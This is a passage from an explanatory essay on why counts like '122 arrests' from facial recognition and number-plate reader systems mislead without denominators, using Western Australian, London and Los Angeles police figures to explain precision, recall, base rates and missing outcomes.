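# AI success claims without denominators, and what honest reporting requires

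## What does a claim such as "led to 122 arrests" leave out?

Many organisations use AI systems to look for something rare in a large stream, such as wanted people in a crowd, attacks in network traffic or abusive accounts among millions. When these organisations (*deployers*) report results to the public, they usually give a count, such as arrests made or attacks blocked. This count is a *numerator*. Deployers often leave out the *denominator*, the total that the count comes from, such as faces scanned, alerts raised or hours of use. A reader who knows only that a system "led to 122 arrests" cannot tell whether that is many or few.

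The 122 arrests come from a trial of live facial recognition that police in Western Australia ran from 22 June to 31 October 2026. WA Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, the web page for the trial, describes how the system worked. Cameras on or near a marked police van detected people's faces. Software made a biometric template of each face (a numerical description of its features), compared it with pictures of people on an "alert list", and scored the similarity. If the score passed a level that the police had set beforehand, the *threshold*, the system raised an *alert*, and officers looked at the match and decided whether to approach the person. The list held people with outstanding warrants, suspects in serious offences, missing people, and people under legal restrictions, including registered sex offenders.

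The force also published totals, called *stage counts*, for several stages of this process, from everything examined to the final outcomes. Readers can divide one stage count by another to calculate rates.

| Count | Total | Faces scanned for each one | Share of the 292 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 1,380,882 | | |
| Alerts | 292 | 4,729 | 100% |
| Registered sex offenders engaged with | 146 | 9,458 | 50% |
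| Arrests | 122 | 11,319 | 41.8% |
| People identified for a welfare check | 10 | 138,088 | 3.4% |
| Incorrect alerts | 9 | 153,431 | 3.1% |

The police scanned about 11,300 faces for each arrest. If each arrest began with an alert of its own, about 42% of alerts ended in an arrest, but EconoTimes' *Western Australia Facial Recognition Trial Reports 122 Arrests, Alert Links Unspecified* (2026) points out that the police summary omits how many arrests followed directly from alerts. The most common outcome, accounting for half of all alerts, was that officers were led to a registered sex offender. The summary also omits how many of those 146 people were breaking any rule by being where they were.

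Averages over the whole trial also hide large differences between places. The police took the van to the Perth Royal Show three times and scanned 223,749 faces there, about a sixth of the trial's total, with 15 alerts and three arrests. They made one arrest for every 74,600 faces scanned at the show, compared with one for every 9,700 everywhere else.

Some alerts have no stated outcome. The four outcomes in the table add up to 287, five fewer than the 292 alerts, and the gap could be larger because the categories probably overlap. *Facial recognition trial targets Swan* (Mould, 2026) lists 33 alerts in the first week but 42 outcomes: 18 arrests, 21 registered sex offenders, two welfare checks and one false alert. Either the police counted some people twice, such as a registered sex offender with an outstanding warrant, or some outcomes did not begin with an alert. Without that first week,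 the final totals leave 259 alerts and only 245 outcomes. If the police counted the same way throughout, at least 14 alerts ended in some way that the summary does not cover. Perhaps officers lost the person in the crowd, or looked at the pictures and decided against an approach.

Even the simple counts differ slightly between reports. For the same first week, Mould reported one false alert, while Bunch, in *AI-assisted face-scanning tech nabbing wanted people*, reported two. Biometric Update's *Western Australia’s LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation* also gives two, along with 19 arrests. One extra error is negligible among 130,000 faces, but among 33 alerts it raises the share that were wrong from 3% to 6%.

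### Nine errors, two error rates

The police page gives the errors as "9 incorrect alerts (0.00065%)" and presents this as a sign of high accuracy. The percentage is a share of the 1,380,882 faces, but it comes right after the number of alerts, so a hasty reader could take it for a share of alerts. Nine errors are 3.08% of the 292 alerts, a figure more than 4,700 times as large. Radar Digital's *Facial recognition in Australia* (2026) compares the two percentages and correctly calls both mathematically correct, though they matter to different people.

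Someone who is not on the list and is about to walk past the van wants to know the chance that the system will wrongly pick them out. This is the *false positive rate*, the share of harmless cases that the system wrongly flags, and here it is about 1 in 153,000. (Strictly, the denominator should exclude people who really were on the list, but they are too few to change the figure. The rate is also per pass. The system deletes every unmatched face immediately, so it presumably counts a commuter who walks by twice as two faces.) An officer looking at an alert, or anyone else deciding how much to trust one, needs the *precision*, the share of alerts that are correct. Here it is 283 out of 292, or 96.9%.

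The police figure, quoted alone, would look just as good for a useless system. If the cameras had raised only nine alerts in the whole trial, all of them wrong, the error rate per face would still have been 0.00065%. London's Metropolitan Police uses the same denominator. Its *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* compares 12 false alerts with more than three million faces.

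Civil Liberties Australia, a campaign group, disputed the police percentage on different grounds. Its chief executive, Bill Rowlings, accused the police of "severely gilding the lily" and said nobody would know the true rate until the 122 people had been to court, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026), which relays a report in the Guardian. On this view, if half of them escape conviction, the "incorrect" rate is 50%.

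Rowlings has a point in wanting to follow cases to the end, since an arrest is not yet a result, but the conviction rate would be a poor measure of the cameras. A court can acquit someone whom the system identified correctly. Mould reports that 16 of the 18 people arrested in the first week had active warrants, and an arrest on a warrant has found the right person if the name matches, whatever happens at the trial. A conviction rate would also miss the errors that the police admitted. In the same account, Commissioner Col Blanch said that officers arrested none of the nine people wrongly flagged, so those nine are not among the 122 and a conviction rate would leave them out.

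Blanch also said that each of the nine false alerts led officers to question the person. Yet the Western Australian police describe human review of every alert, before anyone acts on it, as one of their main safeguards. If so, either the review never stopped a wrong match, or the police left the wrong matches it stopped out of the nine. The second possibility would explain some of the 14 or more alerts with no stated outcome. The Home Office's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026), which covers a British government trial at a ferry port, avoids this ambiguity by listing incorrect alerts and incorrect interventions in separate columns. Even if 14 unexplained alerts in Western Australia were all errors, the share of wrong alerts would rise from 3% to about 8%, and the great majority would still be right.

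Expressing the nine wrong stops as a rate does not settle how much they matter. RTRFM's *WA Facial Recognition Trial Raises Ethical Questions* (2026) quotes the ethicist Adam Andreotta of Curtin University, who would judge success by how well innocent people fare when the system gets things wrong. To apply that test, one would want to know how long each stop lasted, what the officers did, and who the nine people were. WA Police Force's *Equality Impact Assessment* (2026), written before the trial, committed the force to monitoring alerts, arrests and complaints by ethnicity, but EconoTimes found no demographic breakdown in the summary. Nine cases are probably too few to reveal a pattern, but 292 alerts and 122 arrests might be enough.

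### The cell with no number

When a person passes the camera, the system either flags them or does not, and they are either on the list or not. A two-by-two table can show all four possible outcomes.

| | On the alert list | Not on the alert list |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 283 correct alerts (292 less the 9 errors) | 9 false alerts |
| **Not flagged** | **Misses: no figure in the police summary** | 1,380,590 less the misses |

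Precision uses only the top row and is 283 out of 292 (283 + 9). The false positive rate uses the right-hand column. *Recall* and the *base rate* both need the left-hand column, which the police summary leaves incomplete. Recall is the share of real cases that the system flags, which in this trial means the share of listed people passing the van who set off an alert. The base rate is the share of all cases examined that are real cases, which here means the share of all passers-by who were on the list.

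Without the number of misses, nobody can calculate recall or the base rate. If recall was 90%, about 314 listed people walked by and the system missed 31 of them. If recall was 50%, it missed 283, and if recall was 10%, it missed more than 2,500. In all three cases, precision is 96.9% and every other number in the police summary stays the same. The length of the list does not help much. News reports put it at around 4,000 people (Biometric Update) or 8,000 (Bunch), but we would also need to know how many of them took a train from Midland on a given afternoon. The published totals do set a minimum for the base rate. If every alert not counted as an error was right, at least 283 of the 1,380,882 passes were by someone on the list, which is at least 1 in 4,900.

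The missing count of misses matters more than usual here because the police choose the threshold for an alert. Raising it produces fewer false alerts but more misses, since the system ignores weaker resemblances, some of which are the right person in bad light or ten years older. A low count of false alerts is therefore partly a result of the police's choice, and the misses that come with it go unreported. The force acknowledges this trade-off in its equality assessment, where it plans for high thresholds "to minimise false positives" and lists circumstances that could lead to missed identifications, such as old reference photographs, children under fourteen and facial surgery. On its web page, the force calls the threshold "conservative" but gives no number. The Home Office published the threshold for its port trial, 0.64, beside the results. A threshold alone doesn't reveal the recall,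 but an outsider who has it can at least look for tests of the same software at the same setting.

There are such tests. According to WA Police Force's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025), the force planned to use NEC's NeoFace Watch with the algorithm that London's police use, and Britain's National Physical Laboratory and the American standards institute NIST have both evaluated that algorithm. The force's web page says that testing found high accuracy "in controlled environments", which is a fair caveat because a bus station is not a controlled environment. In the privacy assessment, the force also committed to reviewing detection accuracy as well as false positives after each deployment. So the police may have some estimate of the misses, but they cannot have got it from the system's ordinary operation, because the van deletes every face that does not match. This protects the privacy of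 passers-by, but it also destroys the only record in which anyone could look for a wanted person the system missed. Counting misses requires a separate test, such as putting volunteers' pictures on the list and having the volunteers walk past the camera.

### When a small error rate means mostly wrong alerts

Precision, base rate, recall and false positive rate are tied together, and the connection is the main reason why a percentage like 0.00065% is hard to interpret alone. Let *N* people pass the camera. Write *p* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate. Then *p·N* people are on the list, and the system correctly flags *r·p·N* of them. The other *(1 − p)·N* are not on the list, and it wrongly flags *f·(1 − p)·N* of those. Precision is the correct alerts divided by all alerts, and *N* cancels:

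precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

In both columns, one million people walk past, 1 in 10,000 of them is on the list, and the system catches 90% of those who are. Only the false positive rate differs.

| | f = 0.1% | f = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| People on the list | 100 | 100 |
| Correct alerts | 90 | 90 |
| Misses | 10 | 10 |
| People not on the list | 999,900 | 999,900 |
| False alerts | about 1,000 | about 10 |
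| Precision | about 8% | about 90% |

A vendor could truthfully describe a system with a false positive rate of 0.1% as right about 99.9% of innocent people, even though eleven in twelve of its alerts are wrong. There are ten thousand innocent people for every wanted one, so even 0.1% of the innocent people far outnumber all the wanted people. In the right-hand column, the false positive rate is a hundred times lower, and most alerts are correct.

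Comparing *f* with *r·p*, the rate of correct alerts, quickly shows whether most of a system's alerts are right or wrong. When the two are about equal, half the alerts are wrong. In the example, this happens at a false positive rate of 0.009%. Even a very small *f* isn't enough on its own to show that most alerts are right.

Electronic Frontiers Australia (2026), a digital rights group, made this argument about Western Australia on 23 June, as soon as the trial began. It asked readers to imagine 100,000 innocent commuters, a single suspect and a false positive rate of 0.1%, which would produce 100 false alarms and a 99% chance that any given alert points at an innocent person. The arithmetic is right, but the inputs were far too pessimistic for this trial. At 0.1% the police would have had about 1,380 false alerts, and they reported nine, a rate about 150 times lower. Listed people were also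 at least twenty times as common among the passers-by as in the example. With both corrections, the share of wrong alerts drops from 99% to the observed 3%. Warnings about what a system might do need to be checked against real totals just as claims of success do, and this warning was wrong as a forecast for the trial.

The group's 0.1% did have a basis. The Home Office trial at the Welsh port of Holyhead had aimed for a false alert rate of 0.1%, as Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition* reported. The cameras scanned about 7,500 faces and produced no false alerts, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. If the true rate were 0.04%, a run of 7,500 faces would still produce no false alerts about one time in twenty. With the base rate and recall of the worked example, a rate of 0.04% would mean that four alerts in five were wrong. Mostly wrong alerts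 have also been reported in practice. iTnews' *UK face recognition systems 'dangerously inaccurate'* relayed a finding by the campaign group Big Brother Watch that London's police were misidentifying people more than nine times in ten.

A more recent example comes from London's railway stations, where British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports one false alert and no correct ones. The error rate is about 0.0003% of faces scanned, less than half the figure that the Western Australian police present as a sign of high accuracy, but 100% of alerts. One alert is very little evidence for judging the software, and it would be unfair to call this system worse than the one in Perth. Perhaps hardly anyone on the list used those stations, or perhaps many did and the cameras missed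 them; the two published counts are compatible with either. But they do show that a tiny error rate per face is not evidence that the alerts were reliable.

For the same reason, the Western Australian figures would be a poor guide to results elsewhere. If the false positive rate stayed at 0.00065% and recall at 90%, but the van moved to a crowd in which one person in a million was on the list, the system would raise about 6.5 false alerts and 0.9 correct ones per million faces, a precision of 12%. Precision depends on the place and the list as well as the system, so a deployer cannot take it from somebody else's trial, and the good result in Perth does not show that the next city will get one.

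### Arrests that might have happened anyway

So far we have discussed whether the alerts were right. The claim that a system *led to* 122 arrests is also a claim about cause. Judging it requires knowing the *counterfactual*, or what would have happened over the same period without the system.

On the trial's first day, Mould reports, the cameras at Midland Gate Shopping Centre flagged a 40-year-old man wanted over an assault in one of the centre's shops the day before, and officers arrested and charged him. But the police were already looking for him, and he had returned to the building where the assault had allegedly taken place. Without the cameras, they might have found him that week, in a year, or never. The same doubt applies to most of the first week's arrests, because an active warrant means that the police were already looking for the person. Every deployment also put a team of officers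 in a busy public place, and that alone would presumably have led to some arrests.

In The Greek Herald's *Zempilas backs WA facial recognition trial*, Commissioner Blanch says the technology is meant, in part, to speed up identification and arrests. That is a reasonable aim, but measuring it would require a different numerator, such as how many days or months earlier the police reached each person, and a denominator in officers' hours. The summary includes neither. It does include the number of deployments, 100, which works out at about 1.2 arrests each.

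In September, when the count stood at 79 arrests, Commissioner Blanch called the arrests only part of the story and pointed to safer communities and visible deterrence, according to 6PR's *Police hail deterrence as real success of AI facial recognition trial* (2026). Bunch had earlier reported Blanch as saying that shoplifting was down in the areas where the police deployed the cameras. Bunch's report gives no figures for the weeks before, or for similar shopping centres that the van did not visit, to compare against. Shoplifting may well have fallen, but marked vans and officers plausibly deter thieves with or without facial recognition. Deterrence also makes the arrest count hard to interpret. Arrests fall if wanted people see the signs and stay away, and rise if they do not, so a deployer who claims both effects can present either result as a success.

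A comparison would have been easiest to arrange before the trial began. The state's privacy regulator, the Office of the Information Commissioner, said that the police did not invite it to any formal consultation and that it provided no input into the design (OIC WA, 2026). The police are now evaluating the trial internally, against performance measures that their web page does not list. As of early November, they had announced no date for publishing the result, according to EconoTimes.

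A count of arrests omits four things: the total examined, the errors, the misses and the counterfactual. Most of the analysis above depends on the first two, which the Western Australian police published. A deployer can get those figures by running the system and checking its alerts. But no log records the misses (wanted people whom the cameras failed to recognise) or the counterfactual (arrests that officers would have made without the cameras), so a deployer who wants those figures has to plan for them before the first van goes out.

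## What do police figures on live facial recognition show?

Police in England and Wales have used live facial recognition for much longer than police in Perth. Leapwise Advisory, a policing consultancy, counted 613 deployments between 2015 and late September 2025 (Jacques, 2025, *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability*). London's Metropolitan Police carried out 203 in roughly the last year of that period. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces were using the technology, according to Parliament's science office, POST.

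The Metropolitan Police published an annual report for September 2024 to September 2025 and keeps a public log with a row for each deployment. This year's log, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), runs from 6 January to 16 October. It has no totals, so the right-hand column below gives the sums of its 295 rows. The sums are approximate because a few rows contain errors (one lists 12 outcomes for 10 alerts).

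| | Sept 2024 to Sept 2025 | 6 Jan to 16 Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 203 | 295 |
| Faces scanned | 3,147,436 | about 4.65 million |
| Alerts | 2,077 | 2,878 |
| False alerts | 10 | 17 |
| Arrests | 962 | 1,496 |
| Faces scanned per arrest | 3,272 | about 3,100 |
| Arrests as a share of alerts | 46% | 52% |
| False alerts as a share of faces | 0.0003% | 0.0004% |
| False alerts as a share of alerts | 0.5% | 0.6% |

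The Metropolitan Police's results are good. *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), the force's announcement of its annual report, gives the error rate as 0.0003% of faces. The error rate per alert is also low, at about one in 200, compared with one in 32 in Western Australia. The force deserves credit for publishing the totals for each deployment, which let anyone check this. Its critics can also use these records. Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, has tracked the deployments for years and published a rival account, *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (2026).

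Comparisons between places still depend on the denominator. In Westminster, police scanned more than a million faces in 34 deployments during 2025 and made 147 arrests, Biometric Update reports. That is at least 6,800 faces per arrest, about twice the figure for London as a whole in the annual report's year. Yet Westminster deployments averaged 4.3 arrests each, close to the London average of 4.7. The number of faces scanned per arrest is more relevant to privacy, while arrests per deployment are more useful for planning officers' shifts.

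*LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) lists 549 arrests of people wanted by the courts, 347 of people wanted by the force itself, and 85 for breaches of conditions. These add up to 981, which is 19 more than the 962 arrests. The most likely explanation is that some people fell into two categories, for example because both a court and the police wanted them.

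### The correct alerts that led to no arrest

Subtracting the 10 errors and 962 arrests from the 2,077 alerts leaves 1,105. On the force's figures, these alerts identified the right person but did not lead to an arrest. The force did not report what happened after them, but one example in its announcement may help explain the gap. At the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2025, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three of them in breach of their conditions. The other 27 were presumably free to go. Police put such people on the list to check on them, so an alert can be correct, and perhaps useful, without giving officers a reason to arrest anyone.

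The 2026 log has separate columns for other outcomes and for "no action". About 312 alerts (11%) ended in another outcome and 1,051 (37%) in no action. If the previous year's alerts divided between these two categories in the same ratio, roughly 850 of the 1,105 led to no action. The log contains no definition of "no action". It could cover a routine check on a sex offender who was obeying the rules, an out-of-date list entry for a man whose warrant had already lapsed, or a missed arrest of a suspect who disappeared into the crowd.

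Big Brother Watch (2025) read the annual report as showing that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. The totals support only a slightly weaker claim, that most alerts did not end in an arrest, because some people who were wanted may have got away and one person can set off several alerts. Even that claim no longer holds for 2026, when 52% of alerts ended in an arrest.

The log also has separate columns for confirmed and unconfirmed true alerts, and for confirmed and unconfirmed false alerts. In 2026 the force recorded about 50 alerts as true but unconfirmed and none as false but unconfirmed, so it seems to have counted an alert as correct whenever officers failed to establish who someone was. Even if all 50 were errors, the share of wrong alerts would rise only from 0.6% to about 2.3%. But the convention would matter a great deal for a force whose officers rarely caught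 up with the people flagged.

### Hours, costs and court results

The log gives the length of each deployment, usually four to six hours, and arrests average very roughly one per hour of camera time. It doesn't give the number of officers present, and one arrest an hour is much more impressive for a team of three than for a team of thirty. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* also bases its rate, from the Croydon pilot, on operating time rather than the number of officers.

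British Transport Police's trial at London stations, which produced a single false alert, is a rare case where the cost is public. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that by its end the trial had cost £320,000, scanned more than 500,000 faces and led to no arrests directly from facial recognition.

The Metropolitan Police reports that of the more than 1,400 people arrested in total by October 2025, over 1,000 had been charged or cautioned. This is more informative than a count of arrests, but a charge is not a conviction. Charges are also an odd measure for the largest category, people wanted by the courts, because many of them had presumably been charged before they passed a camera. For them, it would be more useful to know whether the court case then went ahead. In its announcement, the Met also says that over a quarter of the arrests involved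 violence against women and girls, but it does not say what the rest were for.

### How much the error rate has fallen

South Wales Police began using live facial recognition in 2017. In early publicity, the force reported more than 2,000 "positive matches" and over 450 arrests in about nine months, which it credited to "Identify", its name for searches of stored pictures. At the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, the live cameras produced 2,470 alerts, of which 173 were correct, a precision of 7%. The force blamed poor pictures supplied by other agencies. That may well have been part of the cause, but readers would not have known from the publicity that 93% of these live alerts were wrong.

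London has improved in a similar way. South East Londoner calculates from the deployment records that false alerts fell from 87.5% of all alerts in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. The 2020 figure is uncertain because 87.5% is seven eighths and could come from as few as eight alerts, but the 2025 figure is based on thousands of alerts and the South Wales figure on 2,470. Whatever the exact size of the fall, old warnings that these systems are wrong nine times in ten no longer match what British police report. Better algorithms and stricter thresholds probably both contributed.

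Sussex Police went a step further and claimed "100 percent" accuracy, on the basis of 61 alerts with no known error. To see what such a record can show, suppose that a share *q* of the system's alerts is wrong in the long run. The chance that *n* independent alerts are all correct is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. A common convention is to rule out any *q* for which this chance is below 5%. Solving (1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

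*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 61 alerts, the upper limit is 3/61, or about 4.9% (4.8% without the approximation). So the Sussex record is compatible with a system that gets one alert in 21 wrong. A force would need about 300 alerts without an error to bring the limit down to 1%.

By the same convention, London's ten errors in 2,077 alerts put the upper limit on the share of false alerts at about 0.8%. London's record is therefore much stronger evidence of accuracy than the perfect one. The "100 percent" figure can at most describe precision, since it leaves out the misses.

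The rule also applies to a claim that the Metropolitan Police makes with some pride, that nobody was arrested because of a false alert. There were ten false alerts. Officers did not stop four of the people at all, and they spoke to the other six for under five minutes each. This is reassuring about those ten people, and it shows human review doing some work, which the Western Australian figures did not. But with only ten cases, zero arrests is compatible with a long-run rate as high as one arrest in four false alerts. (The approximation is poor for so small a number, and the exact limit is 26%.)

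A false alert can also lead to a long stop. In February 2024, before the annual report's year began, the cameras wrongly flagged Shaun Thompson near London Bridge. Officers held him for 30 minutes and threatened him with arrest, although he showed them several identity documents, according to South East Londoner. He later joined a legal challenge to the force's policy, but the challenge failed in April 2026. In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, the judges, Holgate and Farbey (2026), considered whether the policy was lawful, which is a separate question from how often the cameras are right.

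### What the National Physical Laboratory measured

None of these street figures includes misses. The best evidence on misses comes from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, which tested the algorithm used by the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police and published the results in 2023. The testers put pictures of about 400 volunteers on a watchlist and had the volunteers walk past police cameras among the public.

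At a threshold of 0.6, recall was 89%. The false positive rate rose with the length of the watchlist. The system wrongly flagged about 1 passer-by in 60,000 with 1,000 people on the list, and about 1 in 6,000 with 10,000 people. This is expected because the software compares each face with every picture on the list, and each comparison is another chance of a mistake. Both results correspond to one error in about 60 million comparisons.

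We can use this to predict how many false alerts there should have been in London. Most of the 2026 watchlists held between 17,000 and 19,000 people. At one error in 60 million comparisons, a list of 17,500 would give one false alert for about every 3,400 faces. Scanning 4.65 million faces would therefore have produced more than 1,300 false alerts, but the log has 17.

Most of the gap is presumably due to the threshold. The log lists a minimum setting of 0.64 for every deployment, stricter than the 0.6 at which the laboratory found 89% recall. For the same reason, recall on London's streets is probably lower than 89%, though it is hard to say by how much. Wanted people may also be harder to recognise than volunteers, if their pictures are old or they have noticed the signs and pulled up a hood. Quoting 89% recall next to ten false alerts combines the recall at one setting with the errors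 at another.

The annual report lists 2,067 correct alerts. Even if recall had been 89%, people on the list would have passed the cameras about 2,320 times, and the system would have missed them about 255 times. At 70% recall, there would have been almost 900 misses.

Recall might vary a lot between streets, but the log isn't enough to confirm it. In Deptford on 27 July 2026, the cameras scanned 2,871 faces and raised seven alerts, one for every 410 faces. In Leicester Square on 6 August, they scanned 28,189 faces and raised one alert. The alert rate was about 70 times as high in Deptford. People on the watchlist may have been that much more common there, since tourists are unlikely to be on a London police watchlist, or the cameras may have missed more people in Leicester Square's denser crowds. I suspect the first explains most of the difference, but only a test with known people in each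 place could separate the two.

### Eight of the ten were Black

Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in the year the annual report covers were Black. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch called this "disturbing", while the force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance "not statistically significant", according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* (2025).

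The sample is small. By the usual 95% standard, eight out of ten is compatible with a long-run share anywhere from 44% to 97%. Small samples can still reveal large differences, but whether this one does depends on the share of people walking past the cameras who were Black, which the published figures do not include. If false alerts fell on passers-by regardless of ethnicity, the chance of eight or more Black people among ten would depend on that share as follows.

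| Black share of passers-by | Chance of at least 8 in 10 |
|---|---|
| 13.5% (London's population in the 2021 census) | about 1 in 260,000 |
| 27% (about the highest share in any London borough) | about 1 in 1,400 |
| 40% | about 1 in 80 |
| 50% | about 1 in 18 |

Compared with passers-by, the result is consistent with chance only if nearly half of the people scanned were Black. The force sends its vans to particular high streets, where the crowd can differ from the borough's population, but half seems too high for an average over 203 deployments. So I find the claim of no significant imbalance hard to accept on this comparison. The force may have compared the ten with another group, such as everyone who set off an alert. If around half of those people were Black, eight out of ten would be consistent with chance.

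The second comparison addresses a different question, which affects what we can conclude about the software from the ten cases. A false alert needs a passer-by and a similar-looking person on the watchlist. If Black people are over-represented on the list, a Black passer-by is compared with more people who share some of their features, and will be falsely flagged more often even if the software is equally good at telling any two people apart. This is as unfair to the passer-by as bias in the software would be, but it needs a different remedy, because a better algorithm would do little about a skewed list.

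Jacques reports that the force also relies on the laboratory test, saying it found the system accurate and balanced across ethnicity and gender at the thresholds the force uses, a minimum of 0.6 and typically 0.64. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at 0.6, but it found significantly more false alerts for Black people below that. This is a good reason to keep the threshold high, but weaker evidence that the imbalance disappears when it is. A high threshold leaves few false alerts to compare, so only a very large difference can reach significance.

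The force has more data that would help. Its 2026 log does not list ethnicity for the 17 confirmed false alerts. Adding them to the ten would nearly triple the sample.

### Searches of stored photographs

Police also use *retrospective* facial recognition. Officers take a picture from a crime, such as a still from a shop's camera, and search for the face among at least 16.5 million facial records in the Police National Database. The software lists the most similar faces, an operator checks them, and investigators receive any that look right. As with live facial recognition, a face must meet a similarity threshold to appear as a possible match, and the choice of threshold has led to a serious dispute.

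The National Physical Laboratory tested the national database's algorithm, made by Cognitec, and the Home Office published the results in December 2025. At a low threshold, searches for people who were not in the database wrongly returned a possible match for 0.04% of white people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people. The figure for Black women was 9.9%. The Home Office acknowledged the bias and asked the police inspectorate to investigate, but said that training and established procedures protected the public. The data protection regulator, the ICO, had learned of the problem only the week before. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

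The police had known about the bias for longer. The journalism unit Liberty Investigates found that the National Police Chiefs' Council had ordered a stricter threshold to reduce it (cited in Big Brother Watch's 2026 response to a government consultation). Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the order the following month. Under the stricter setting, the share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

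For every 100 searches, then, 42 that used to produce a possible match no longer did. Whether this was a loss to the police depends on how many of those 42 had included the right person. If 30 had, the stricter setting was discarding many good leads, and the forces had good reason to object. If only two had, officers lost little and were spared the work of pursuing the wrong people. The fall from 56% to 14% is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether the forces were right. A count of leads is higher under whichever setting returns more faces, whether or not they are the right ones.

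The forces could reasonably defend a loose threshold by saying that a wrong lead does little harm if a person checks it, but this defence depends entirely on the checking. In November 2026, the police inspectorate (HMICFRS) reported that some investigators took a search result for evidence, not knowing that it was intelligence to follow up, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays the Guardian's account. Some did not always make enough other enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a small number of cases, officers relied on a result so heavily that they took inappropriate action. Inspectors also found officers searching with blurred pictures or pictures of several faces, and forces keeping custody photographs that they should have deleted. The algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people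 from ethnic minorities.

Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the police chiefs' council, said the police remained committed to responsible use and welcomed the inspectors' recognition of the technology's "exciting possibilities". But the findings weaken the main argument for tolerating a loose threshold. If investigators sometimes skip the checks, police will follow more wrong leads to innocent people, and the laboratory's results suggest that those people will disproportionately be Black or Asian.

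Police in the UK ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to 31 March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a face-comparison vendor that cites the inspectorate. That is about 215,600 searches. The 74% measures only how often the software returned a possible match, though it looks like a success rate. It would be much more useful to know how many of those matches were correct, how many arrests followed, and how many of those arrests were mistaken. CaraComp also reports that inspectors found police do not always log their use of the technology. If a search isn't logged, nobody can later trace an arrest back to the match that prompted it.

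## What happens to police alerts when an auditor follows them up?

Auditors in a few American cities have tried to find out what police alerts led to. They could usually trace an alert only as far as officers had recorded it on forms, which were not designed for tracking results.

### Los Angeles: 50,180 alerts, 5,911 number plates

Automatic number plate readers photograph passing vehicles, and software compares each plate with "hot lists" of vehicles that are stolen or linked to a crime or a missing person. In Los Angeles, a match raises an alert on a patrol car's computer. The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General examined what came of the alerts from August and September 2025 in its *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026).

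| Count | Total | Share of the 5,911 plates |
|---|---|---|
| Plates read, all cameras | 210,568,103 | |
| Alerts, cameras inside patrol cars only | 50,180 | |
| Different plates among those alerts | 5,911 | 100% |
| "No action taken", or no entry | 4,575 | 77% |
| Entry that did not match what happened | 1,182 | 20% |
| Stolen vehicles recovered | 337 | 5.7% |
| Plate correct, but vehicle not stolen | 161 | 2.7% |
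| Stops that ended in arrest (74 arrests) | 68 | 1.2% |

The reads and the alerts were counted from different sets of cameras, so dividing one by the other, which gives one alert for every 4,200 plates, doesn't produce a reliable alert rate. The reads come from every camera the police use, including 298 on poles and 140 on the roofs of patrol cars, while the alert count covers only the cameras inside about 1,500 patrol cars. The Inspector General had to leave out alerts from the roof cameras because their software keeps no record of what officers did next.

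There were also many more alerts than vehicles. Each plate set off 8.5 alerts on average, partly because several patrol cars often arrive at the same scene and each reads the plate. A stolen car surrounded by six patrol cars can therefore look like six hits.

The shares in the last column add up to more than 100%, so the categories must overlap. "No action taken" and the mismatched entries together account for 5,757 plates, which leaves 154 for everything else, but officers recovered 337 stolen vehicles. If each recovery involved one plate, at least 183 of them came from alerts that officers had logged as "no action taken" or logged wrongly.

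The form's design explains much of this. Officers choose one result from a list in software made by Axon. If they choose nothing, the software enters "no action taken". The 4,575 plates in that category could therefore include some that an officer ignored on the way to an emergency, and others where an officer stopped the driver, let them go and never touched the form. Officers also cannot choose two results, so one who recovers a stolen car and arrests the driver has to leave out either the recovery or the arrest.

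Arrests were the only outcome the Inspector General could check properly, by watching body camera video and reading the police reports. The form contained 85 entries for arrests or criminal charges. These corresponded to 68 stops and 74 arrests, so counting entries would have overstated the number of arrests by 15%.

In the 161 cases where the vehicle was not stolen, the camera read the plate correctly and the plate was on the list, but the list was out of date, for example because the owner already had the car back. A vendor could fairly count all 161 as accurate reads, but for the drivers they were false alerts, about one for every two stolen vehicles recovered.

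Such errors can be dangerous. In 46 of the 68 stops that ended in arrest, officers used "high-risk" tactics, which typically means calling for backup and a helicopter, drawing their weapons and ordering people out of the car. But the Inspector General reviewed video only for stops that ended in arrest. There is no count of how many of the 161 vehicles officers stopped, or of how many people in them faced these tactics.

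A better form would ask separately whether the plate was right, whether the list was right, whether officers stopped the vehicle, and how the stop ended. It would have no default answer, and a shared incident number would let an analyst merge entries from several patrol cars. The Inspector General recommended a standard process for recording stops that begin with an alert. Until the police have one, even an honest analyst can't report how often these alerts lead officers to stop the wrong person.

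None of this makes the 337 recovered vehicles worthless. Detectives also search the stored reads when investigating past crimes, and the review did not try to count those results. (Whether patrols would have found the vehicles anyway is a separate question, for a later section.)

### Oakland's 1.09 million alerts

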